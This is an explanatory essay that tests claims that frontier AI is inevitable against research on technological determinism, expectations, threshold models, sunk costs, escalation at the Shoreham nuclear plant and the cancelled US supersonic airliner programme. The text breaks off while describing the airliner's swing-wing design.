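# Cancelled Megaprojects and the Claim That AI Is Inevitable

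## What does it mean to call a technology inevitable, and who says it of AI?

Technological inevitability is the idea that a technology will arrive whatever people decide about it. Company executives, US senators and the officials who write national AI strategies have talked about frontier AI this way. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Many developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually refers to AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks.

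Governments and companies in the United States have abandoned large technical programmes after spending heavily on them, including a supersonic airliner, the Superconducting Super Collider (a giant particle accelerator) and many nuclear reactors. These cases show how large programmes end and help test general claims that a technology can't be stopped, though they don't prove that AI will be abandoned too.

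### Basic terms

Most of these programmes count as megaprojects. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, uses the word for ventures that cost a billion dollars or more, take many years to build and involve many public and private backers. The billion-dollar line is a convention; *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) notes that a $100 million project can qualify in some settings, and that some researchers prefer to measure cost against a country's GDP. Frontier AI fits the definition loosely. A single data-centre campus can be a megaproject, but the field as a whole has no common budget or completion date, and it has several rival builders, so ending one project would leave the others running.

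Cancellation here means a decision to end a programme before it delivers what its backers paid for. If a reactor opens six years late, it is delayed, and if a utility builds two of four planned reactors, it has reduced its programme. Neither counts as cancellation. The difference matters for AI because slowing development and stopping it are different aims. Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and offers some benefit. An inevitability narrative is a public account, true or false, in which someone will build the technology whatever anyone else decides, so resistance is pointless.

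### Four claims in one word

"Inevitable" covers at least four claims, and speakers often offer evidence for one of them as if it proved another.

The mildest version of the claim is that someone will make the discovery sooner or later. Without a date, almost nothing could refute this, because however many years pass without the discovery, it could still come later. The claim becomes testable once its defenders name the preconditions. If several societies had the necessary knowledge and tools, wanted the result and still failed to make the discovery, the claim is wrong for that case.

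A bolder claim, known as the race argument, is that a competitor will build the technology if we do not, so stopping would only give up our lead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, finds this argument in most talk of AGI, in the form that if one company fails to get there, another will. Because the argument predicts other people's decisions, we can test it against history. It fails in cases where one country stopped and capable rivals either stopped too or carried on without gaining a worthwhile lead.

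People also say that nobody can undo a technology once the knowledge is out. A society that gave up something it knew how to make would count against this claim, as would a capability that was lost when its suppliers closed and its engineers retired. Whether the claim holds also depends on which technology the speaker means. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but somebody still has to pay for the chips, electricity and staff needed to build its successor.

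Another argument is that progress demands the technology. In a 2023 manifesto analysed in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that more technology can solve any material problem. This argument is a judgement about what ought to happen, so the behaviour of rivals has no bearing on it. A project that leaves people worse off would count against it, as would a cheaper way to get the same benefit. Flyvbjerg gives the example of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. The tunnel works well and passengers like it, but construction ran 80 percent over budget, revenues were half the forecast, and a later economic evaluation concluded that Britain would have been better off without it.

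### The case for inevitability

The classic evidence for inevitability is simultaneous invention. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Adams and Leverrier predicted the existence of Neptune less than a year apart. Cailletet and Pictet both liquefied oxygen in 1877. Bell and Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. The inference is that an invention depends far more on existing knowledge than on any one inventor, so it will come once the preconditions are in place, though nobody can predict exactly when.

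Newer data support this. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a computer search of the scientific literature that identified 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers checked 80 of the heavily cited ones by hand. In 34 cases, separate teams had made the same discovery and said so in their papers. In another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. Because the search selected likely cases, 34 in 80 doesn't estimate how common such coincidences are in science generally, but it does make them hard to dismiss as curiosities.

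The 1922 list is limited as evidence about a project costing billions because it includes only discoveries that someone made, and most of those were within reach of a single scholar or a small workshop. Inventing the telephone a second time, for example, didn't require a vote in a legislature. Some of the coincidences are also loose. Mendel presented his work on heredity in 1865, while the other three names beside his on the list are from 1900. "Sooner or later" meant 35 years in that case, and most people who want to slow AI would regard a delay that long as a complete victory.

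Large economic rewards fill part of the gap, because they give people a reason to pay for expensive attempts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach (2026) quotes him in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and notes that Russell did not explain the figure at the hearing. Russell had also signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so he evidently thought people could resist this pull. Large projects also often return less than promised. Flyvbjerg reports that nine in ten megaprojects overrun their budgets, and that rail projects on average cost 44.7 percent more and attract 51.4 percent less traffic than planned.

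The remaining argument for AI's inevitability is that knowledge spreads. William Dally of the chip designer Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms and send software across the world in a moment.

Together, these points make a serious argument. If many teams have what they need to build a technology, the reward is enormous, and each team can learn from the others' successes, then one team's decision to abstain changes little except who gets there first. Countries and firms that refuse a powerful technology may also lose ground to those that adopt it, until the survivors all seem to have followed the same path. This is plausible over a century, but over ten years, or for one programme with one budget, it leaves people a lot of room to decide otherwise.

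### Technological determinism

Scholars usually discuss this as technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. In a 1990 article on Karl Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings that writers give the term.

On the nomological reading (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology permit only one course of development, whatever people want. On the normative reading, a society lets standards such as efficiency and productivity override its political and ethical judgement, until technology appears to run itself. Other writers mean only that inventions have consequences that nobody foresaw and nobody controls. Bimber argued that only the nomological reading should be called technological determinism, because people can revise their norms, and unforeseen consequences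 show only that people predict poorly, which doesn't mean the path is fixed.

By that standard, the case for inevitability falls short of determinism. Simultaneous invention comes closest, since it suggests that existing knowledge determines which discoveries come next. Rewards and rivalry work through investors, executives and legislators, who choose whether to respond. A race in which each side would stop if the others did is a political problem, though a hard one. The claim that progress requires AI fits Bimber's normative reading, and it has no force for anyone who values something else more than growth.

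### Legislators and executives on AI

Leach studied how these ideas surfaced in the US Senate. She analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on "Oversight of AI", which a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of around three lines each into themes, looking for understandings of AI that the speakers shared. The largest group of witnesses came from the technology industry. (She counts ten of sixteen participants, which does not match her total of 21.) Three ideas kept recurring: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building American values into it.

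Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied the language of inevitability and senators adopted it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasted giving society time to adjust with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it omits the option of not building the system. But some of the language may have come from senators first. She pairs Dally's genie remark with Senator Cory Booker's statement that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third.

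In the exchange that matters most for policy, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause in AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. On Leach's reading, a belief in inevitability led him to rule out legislation that would slow development. The quotation also supports a weaker reading, that Blumenthal thought a pause was unlikely because there were no rules, which a senator is in a position to change. Without a comparison between senators who believed AI was inevitable and senators who did not, the claim that this belief shaped policy remains an interpretation.

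Her stronger argument is that industry witnesses contradicted themselves in their testimony, describing AI as unstoppable but also as so delicate that heavy regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true only if "unstoppable" means that development would continue elsewhere, which is the race argument again.

Executives make the case at greater length in their essays. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett argues that both present AGI as the next step in a history already under way. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to an "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of contested research and investment as "deep learning worked". Barkett observes that this phrasing leaves out the people who made the choices.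 But Altman also says that the path is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", all of which people can withhold.

Barkett's reading of Amodei is more strained. The sentence he relies on, about where humanity "was already headed", refers to democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei qualifies it with "if not inevitably". Amodei has also since changed what he says publicly about slowing AI.

A wider sample gives a more mixed picture. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded each sentence of 14 texts by AI executives from 2017 to 2025 for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He scored each text by the gap between its statements for and against that outlook. The executives ranged from uncritical to fairly self-aware. After ChatGPT appeared, they moved further apart and became more enthusiastic overall. The enthusiasts' dominant story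 combined utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable.

Governments use similar language. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves compare three manifestos, one by the accelerationist Andreessen, one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with present harms. They conclude that every camp treats AI's course as predetermined. That seems too strong for the two institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute holds that communities may refuse harmful systems.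 Someone can consistently believe that nobody could control a superintelligent machine and that people can decline to build one.

These are all readings of texts, and they do not measure how the texts affect people. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both acknowledge this limit in their own methods. Larger-scale research is still scarce, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes in its survey of work on public discussion of AI.

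### A disagreement about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the sharp disagreement among informed people about where AI is going concerns history more than machines. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider this outcome certain, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

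The camps disagree about three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. On this account, none of them has a scientifically proven answer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the last. Kurzweil argues that as each technology levels off, a faster-improving one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks we are in the middle of a single S-shaped curve that will flatten.

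Both kinds of forecast have been wrong before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had earlier extrapolated from coal output, expected technological progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 percent and still rising.

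AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote in January 2025, and some of the doubts they report about its abilities look weaker now. That does not settle whether anyone can stop its development. Their debate is about whether AI will transform society if development continues, and a person can be sure it would and still think governments could halt the work.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantage of having superhuman AI first would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get it. Fisher and Severini argue instead that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), make the same point about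 technology in general: influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences even if determinism is false. Fisher and Severini base their argument about AI on incentives and do not trace the belief's effect on any particular spending decision.

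## How does a belief in inevitability keep a large project going?

A large project needs money and permission from many bodies, and most will commit only if they expect the others to. A shared belief that the project is bound to go ahead assures each body that the others will commit. Once they have committed, they have more reasons to continue, some sound and some not, that have little to do with whether the project was a good idea at the start.

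### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future change what people do in the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that such claims give many technical ventures their momentum. The claims matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but investors still have to fund it.

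*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) gave the field one of its central ideas, that promises turn into requirements. In rough outline, a company promises that a new technology will do something valuable within some number of years, and a few backers find the promise credible and pay for the early work. Once they commit, a supplier that wants the future orders has to build a factory, a competitor has to explain to its shareholders why it has no such programme, and a government has to have a policy. These later participants feel they have no choice, although the first backers chose freely. People then point to the factories, the rival programmes and the policies as proof that the technology is coming.

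That proof is weaker than it looks. A hundred firms' decisions to invest would be good evidence if each had examined the technology for itself. But if ninety-nine invested because the first one did, an outsider learns little more from the hundred investments than from the first.

Van Lente's largest example is the worldwide race for high-definition television. The Japanese broadcaster NHK had developed an analogue system, and in 1986 European governments and manufacturers, afraid of losing their television industry, started a rival analogue programme. American engineers then showed that digital transmission would work, and the European Commission gave up on its own standard in 1993. High-definition television did arrive, as its backers had expected, but on digital systems that displaced the ones Japan and Europe had paid to develop.

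Joly and Le Renard (2021), whose cases include nuclear energy, describe promises as a way to make a new technology look necessary. Frightening forecasts can do this too. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories of disruption by AI have done so well in the media. One possible answer is that governments have a reason to fund AI at home if they expect it to upend their economies whatever they do. Believing that AI is inevitable also lets politicians avoid the question of whether anyone should build it. Leach remarks that assuming inevitability makes legislating easier, and quotes the writer Michael Rothschild's view that "being for or against a natural phenomenon is a waste of time".

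Most of this research consists of case studies of promises that found backers. Promises that nobody took up leave few records, so the studies explain how the process works but not how often it succeeds.

### An illustration with 100 backers

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled what happens when each person's choice depends on how many others have already made it. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the next joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds differ by only one person, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to report a mob of radicals in the first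 case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

The same reasoning works for people deciding whether to leave. The numbers that follow are an invented illustration and do not describe any real project. Suppose a project has 100 backers:

- 20 will stay regardless of what anyone else does.
- 60 will stay as long as at least 70 backers remain.
- 20 will stay as long as at least 95 remain.

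If S(t) is the number of backers in one round and U is the number of unconditional backers still in the project, the number in the next round is

S(t+1) = U + (60 if S(t) ≥ 70) + (20 if S(t) ≥ 95).

Support settles when the number of backers stops changing. If six of the unconditional backers leave, 94 backers remain. That is too few for the 20 most cautious, who also leave, bringing the total to 74. The other 60 need only 70, so they stay. If eleven unconditional backers leave instead, 89 remain, and the 20 most cautious leave too, bringing the total to 69. That is one fewer than the other 60 need, so they also leave, and only nine backers remain.

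| Unconditional backers who leave | Remaining at once | After the cautious 20 decide | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 6 | 94 | 74 | 74 |
| 10 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| 11 | 89 | 69 | 9 |

As departures rise from six to ten, final support slips from 74 to 70, one backer at a time, and an observer might reasonably call it solid. The eleventh departure cuts it by 61, because the 60 conditional backers leave too. Until then, they vote for the budget, praise the project in public and mean what they say, exactly as the unconditional backers do. Their past behaviour doesn't reveal how many departures would make them leave.

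The same 100 people, with the same preferences, could settle at a very different level of support if they started from nothing. The 20 unconditional backers would commit, but nobody else would join them. If 50 of the middle group committed together, the total would reach 70, the last ten of that group would follow, and support would settle at 80. If 15 of the cautious group then committed together, the remaining five would follow, bringing support to 100. Backers usually can't see each other's conditions, so they act on a guess about what the others will do. Anyone who convinces them that the project is certain to proceed can lift support from 20 to 100 without changing anyone's preferences. A convincing rumour that support is about to fall below 70 would have the opposite effect, even if all 100 still backed the project.

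The example is simpler than real life. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) points out that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, and that nearly all later versions of the model assume people act with perfect consistency. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of taking part that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches and passes that person's threshold. A little of this randomness made outcomes less sensitive to who was in the group, and therefore easier to predict.

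Randomness also changes how the 100 backers behave. At the lower of the two main noise levels that Macy and Evtushenko used, average support falls from 100 to 94, 89, 83, 78, 70, 51 and then 21 in successive rounds, even though no block of unconditional backers leaves. The cautious 20 are so close to their limit that about a quarter of them drop out by chance in the first round, and each exit makes the next more likely. This gives several rounds of warning before the collapse. A sudden fall requires either backers who always stay when the count is above their limit and always leave when it is below, or a count that nobody can see.

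The model also treats all backers as equal. Many real projects have veto points, places in the decision process where one body, such as a budget committee or a local permit office, can block the project even if every other backer still supports it.

### The arithmetic of sunk costs

Some backers stay because of money they have already spent and cannot recover. Economists usually advise ignoring this sunk cost, but that advice often favours finishing a bad project.

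Suppose a project will be worth 10 when complete. Its backers approve it on a budget of 6, expecting to gain 4. After they have spent 4, the engineers report that finishing will cost another 8. The total cost is now 12, so the backers should never have started. But they can't recover the 4 they have already spent. If they stop, they lose 4. If they pay the remaining 8, they receive 10 and lose only 2 overall. Finishing is the rational choice unless the remaining cost rises above 10.

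Backers can repeat this reasoning until they have paid far more than the project is worth. Suppose they pay the 8 and then learn that the work needs another 8. They have now spent 12, but they still face a choice to pay 8 for something worth 10, so they continue and end up paying 20 for it. Each decision was correct given the estimate they had. Past spending was no reason to continue, but the overrun was evidence about future costs, so they should not have trusted the second estimate after the first had proved so wrong.

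Bowen and Radzicki (1991) argue in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* that costs which arise only if a project stops may also be crucial to the decision to continue. If the backers in the example would owe 1 in cancellation penalties, continuing makes sense until the remaining cost passes 11. If they could instead sell the unfinished work for 3, the limit falls to 7. Computer chips that other customers would rent lower the limit in this way, but a half-built tunnel barely does because it has almost no other use.

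The race argument adds a cost of stopping to the same calculation. If executives say that giving up would hand a rival a lead worth 5, the limit rises from 10 to 15, and the project can survive overruns that would otherwise end it. Unlike a penalty in a contract, that figure is almost impossible for an outsider to check.

### Escalation of commitment at Shoreham

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The psychologist Barry Staw showed this in a 1976 experiment in which business students allocated a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned it had done badly gave it more in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports that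 researchers repeated the experiment, after registering their plan in advance, and found only partial support for Staw's result.

Most of this research concerned individuals. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) studied how a whole organisation escalates its commitment to a failing project, using the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the 1960s at an estimated cost of $75 million. By the time the company gave it up in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion and the plant had never operated commercially. Inflation and a decision to enlarge the reactor explain only a small part of the increase.

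In Ross and Staw's account, the company's reasons for continuing changed over time. At first they were economic, since demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power was expected to be cheap. As costs rose, managers who had publicly championed the plant also had reputations to defend. Later the company itself depended on the plant, because it had hired specialists to run it and invested so much in it that writing it off might have meant bankruptcy. By then, even a new chief executive with no attachment to the original decision would have had strong reasons to continue.

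Opponents found a way to block the plant only late in the project. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely in an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning, which held up the operating licence. The company spent several more years trying to open the plant, then gave up under a settlement with New York State that let it raise electricity prices, so customers paid for much of the loss. The plant's prospects had been poor for years, but the settlement made it affordable for the company to stop.

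Shoreham is a single case, and researchers picked it because it went so badly. It is also hard to say how much of the persistence was irrational. By the mid-1980s the plant was essentially complete and its construction costs were sunk, so even a modest chance of a licence could justify more legal fees. The clearer mistakes probably came earlier, when most of the money was still unspent and the estimates had already been wrong several times.

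### Understated costs and the hiding hand

A project has to be approved before sunk costs can keep it alive, and a low estimate helps it get approved. Flyvbjerg's 2014 article on megaprojects attributes the overruns it documents mainly to sincere optimism among planners and to promoters who deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits as they compete for funds. Flyvbjerg quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who described the first budget of a civic project as little more than a down payment. Brown advised starting to dig and making the hole so large that the city had to pay to fill it. In the earlier example, promoters would show the backers a cost of 6 until the backers had spent the 4.

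The projects that look best on paper win approval, and they look best because their forecasts are the least accurate. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest." It can happen even if nobody lies. Suppose several teams propose projects that would each deliver the same benefit and actually cost 10, and their honest estimates range from 7 to 13. A careful funder picks the one at 7 and gets an overrun of 43 percent. Competition for funds favors low estimates, so a team that knows this has a reason to lower its own.

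The economist Albert Hirschman defended such mistakes in 1967. He argued that people underestimate the difficulties of a project but also underestimate their own ability to solve them. In his account, a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, so people take on work they would otherwise have refused. Once committed, they find solutions they could not have foreseen. His best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The mill relied on local bamboo, which unexpectedly flowered and died. Its managers found other sources and began research into faster-growing crops, and the mill ended up less dependent on a single source.

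If Hirschman was right, an honest forecast would have stopped some valuable projects, and a belief in inevitability might be a useful illusion. But he drew the idea from eleven projects financed by the World Bank, and a sample like that can miss the hiding hand's failures, because some projects collapse before anyone solves their problems. Flyvbjerg tested the idea in 2016 on 2,062 projects and found that unexpectedly high benefits did not typically make up for unexpectedly high costs. Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, objected in 2018 that comparing forecasts with results misses Hirschman's point about problem-solving. The objection has some force, because builders can learn things from a project that don't show up in its revenue. But funders who hear "we will find a way" still need some reason to think that their project is one of the lucky ones, and Hirschman's theory gives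 them no way to recognise one.

### Learning to like what seems certain

A project also has to overcome resistance from opponents and bystanders. There is some evidence that people view an outcome more favorably when they think it will happen anyway.

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested whether people find an outcome more desirable when they think it is likely. In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, 288 people in northern California each completed one of five versions of a survey. Each version cited a supposed expert forecast, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and asked how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated Gore more favourably when they read that he was likely to win, and Democrats rated him less favourably when they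 read that he was likely to lose. Democrats also rated Bush more favourably when they read that he was likely to win, but this effect was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

In the second experiment, 203 Stanford students rated a possible change in tuition fees. The researchers varied its direction (a rise or a cut), its size (large or small) and its probability (20, 50 or 80 percent). Students found a large increase less objectionable when it was more likely, and a large cut less attractive when it was less likely. The probability of a small change made no difference to their ratings. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise only outcomes they care about. The effect softened students' opinions, but they still much preferred lower fees to higher ones. Each of the twelve versions of the question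 went to only about 17 students.

Ten years later, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that a small remaining doubt can produce the opposite response. They told 76 undergraduates that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce them, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about legislation, those told the change was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those told it was probable viewed them less favourably. The differences came from students who drove often.

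A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using mobile phones while driving. Participants who thought a ban in the United States was certain attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel, while those who thought it was only likely attached more, even when they read that there was quite a small chance that officials would reject it. To check whether participants were simply inferring that a certain ban must be a good one, the researchers told half of them that the ban would apply in India, and in that half certainty made no significant difference.

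The two sets of results partly conflict. In the tuition experiment, approval rose with probability, and an 80 percent chance was enough to soften opinion. In the driving experiments, anything short of certainty provoked resistance. The difference may arise because the driving studies involved a loss of personal freedom and mentioned a vote that could still go the other way. If so, telling people that a technology is certain would quiet opposition, but telling them that it is very likely and still needs a permit might strengthen it.

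Studies of real policies offer some support for the first half of that idea. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies by Laurin, one of them preregistered, of changes that people already expected, including a San Francisco ban on plastic water bottles. People rationalised these changes more once they took effect. The evidence for resistance is less consistent. *Turning Restriction Into Change* reports an experiment, with about 110 people, on a compulsory environmental scheme. Neither an absolute nor a partial restriction provoked significantly more resistance than a voluntary version.

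There appears to be no large independent replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a related test across many laboratories, in which people who argued against their own views changed their attitudes whether or not they had a choice. Psychologists had long held that such people change their attitudes mainly when they feel they chose to make the argument. The test does not overturn the election and speed-limit results, but those results rest on small groups and on effects that were sometimes only just detectable.

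In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of survey respondents that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the groups given early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant ones, and that Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Another researcher, Granulo, told ScienceBlog that his team's experiments suggested such beliefs could change if people heard that democratic choices can shape AI's path. The findings are compatible because Menon and Zhang varied the predicted arrival date, while Granulo described what happens when people learn that they have a say in AI's path.

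## Why did the United States cancel its supersonic airliner?

From 1963 to 1971 the American government funded the development of a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Congress ended the programme after it had cost about $1 billion and before any of the aircraft had flown. Officials had known for years that the plane would be noisy and might lose money, but they kept the programme going until opponents made it an election issue and members of Congress had to vote on it with the public watching.

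### The case for building it

On June 4, 1963, Pan American World Airways announced that it had ordered six Concordes, supersonic airliners that Britain and France were developing together. The next day President Kennedy told graduating cadets at the Air Force Academy that the United States would build a better one. Time reported that this passage was missing from the advance text of his speech.

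President Kennedy called the supersonic transport (SST) aviation's "logical next development". Bell (1974) writes in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* that its promoters presented it for more than a decade as necessary and inevitable progress. General Jewell Maxwell, who ran the programme at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said in 1968 that people would "come to accept the sonic boom" as they had accepted the drawbacks of earlier kinds of transport (Primack and von Hippel, 1974, *The Supersonic Transport*). In August 1970, when the programme was already in serious trouble, President Nixon told a group of schoolchildren that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half.

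The industry was less sure about spending its own money. In 1959 Robert Six of Continental Airlines became the first American airline president to call for supersonic airliners. He told stockholders that each would cost about two and a half times as much as an ordinary jet but do more than three times the work. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* notes that many of his fellow airline heads, who were still paying for their first jets, flinched at the idea. Kennedy capped the government's contribution at $750 million and asked the manufacturers to pay a quarter of the total. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976) reports that within two weeks General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and two other companies told the FAA they did not think they could take part on those terms. Bugos thinks the airlines, left to themselves, would have preferred to wait at least 10 to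 15 years. Even someone certain that supersonic travel would come eventually had no reason to expect it in the 1970s unless a government paid for it.

The race argument did more to win that money. In November 1962 Najeeb Halaby, head of the FAA, warned Kennedy that a successful Concorde would end American leadership in civil aviation, eliminate more than 50,000 jobs and perhaps leave a future president flying in a foreign aircraft. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision quotes his argument the following spring that without an SST the country would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world". *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes the foreign threat as a shield that supporters could raise whenever their other arguments failed.

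Americans had helped to create this rival. Halaby rejected repeated European offers to develop the plane jointly, and Horwitch thinks this aloofness helped drive the British and French together. Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American, ordered Concordes partly to get an American plane, although his order seemed to prove the foreign threat. Before placing it, he told senior officials that he really wanted a larger and faster American aircraft, and he later called the orders "a sort of an insurance program".

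Once the programme was under way, the officials with the best information on Concorde were not very worried about it. In 1964 a presidential committee under Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, took over the main decisions from the FAA. McNamara predicted in May 1965 that the American plane would sell far better than Concorde, and he saw no need to hurry. In January 1966 his economist Stephen Enke went to Paris and London to discuss slowing both programmes in proportion. An agreement would have removed the main reason to race, because neither side would have lost ground. But someone leaked the talks to the British press, the FAA responded with more favourable reports on Concorde's progress, and Horwitch records no agreement.

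The argument that the plane would create jobs didn't depend on whether supersonic travel was coming or who would get there first, and it applied equally well to any other billion dollars of aerospace work. The administration relied on it increasingly in the final debate, when the Department of Transportation sent every member of Congress a map of the subcontracts their state could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, drew up another map for the plane's opponents. He estimated that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received in contracts.

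Kennedy himself had told Congress that the government could redirect or end the SST programme if the technical problems proved too hard, the plane could not cover its costs, or its sonic boom disturbed the public too much.

### Oklahoma City, 1964

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. The boom follows the plane for as long as it stays supersonic, along a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom's strength as a jump in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal allowed 2.0 pounds while the plane accelerated and 1.5 while it cruised, and compared 2.5 to thunder or an explosion at close range.

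The FAA arranged eight supersonic flights a day over Oklahoma City from February to July 1964 to find out what people would tolerate. The flights produced 1,253 sonic booms. Slate (2014) points out that the FAA did not ask the city's elected officials first. The agency could still expect a friendly reception, since one local job in four was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate.

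Researchers from the National Opinion Research Center interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each. They presented the survey as a general one about local life so that people would not guess its purpose. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports the results.

| Period | Average boom under the flight path (pounds per square foot) | More than a little annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
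|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 to April 19 | 1.13 | 37% | over 90% |
| April 20 to June 14 | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| June 15 to July 25 | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

By the end of the test, about 27 percent of residents felt they could not learn to live with the booms. The booms grew stronger during the test, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the change came from louder booms and how much from people getting tired of them. All the flights were in the daytime, and Borsky expected night booms to annoy people more. Fewer than 5 percent of residents complained to the FAA. Most of the others did not know where to complain, and few thought it would do any good.

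Residents' beliefs about the programme were strongly linked to whether they could accept the booms. At the end of the test, 92 percent of those who thought the SST was essential, the local booms were unavoidable and the damage was nil could accept them, compared with 57 percent of those with the opposite views. This looks like the rationalisation that Kay and colleagues found in their experiments, but cause and effect could run the other way, because people who barely noticed the booms had little reason to call them unnecessary.

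Borsky emphasised that an overwhelming majority could live with the booms. Government science advisers looked at the same results and increasingly doubted that the plane could ever fly at supersonic speed over populated areas, but the FAA still assumed it would in many of its sales forecasts.

### The swing wing and the rising price

On the last day of 1966 the FAA chose Boeing over Lockheed to build the airframe, largely because Boeing had proposed a wing that would pivot in flight. The wing would spread wide for take-off and landing, then sweep back for supersonic speed. The only comparable aircraft, a military plane called the F-111, was much smaller. A single bearing in each wing would have to carry the load in flight, and the bearings and the structure around them were so heavy that they left too little capacity for passengers. In October 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing much like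 the one Lockheed had proposed.

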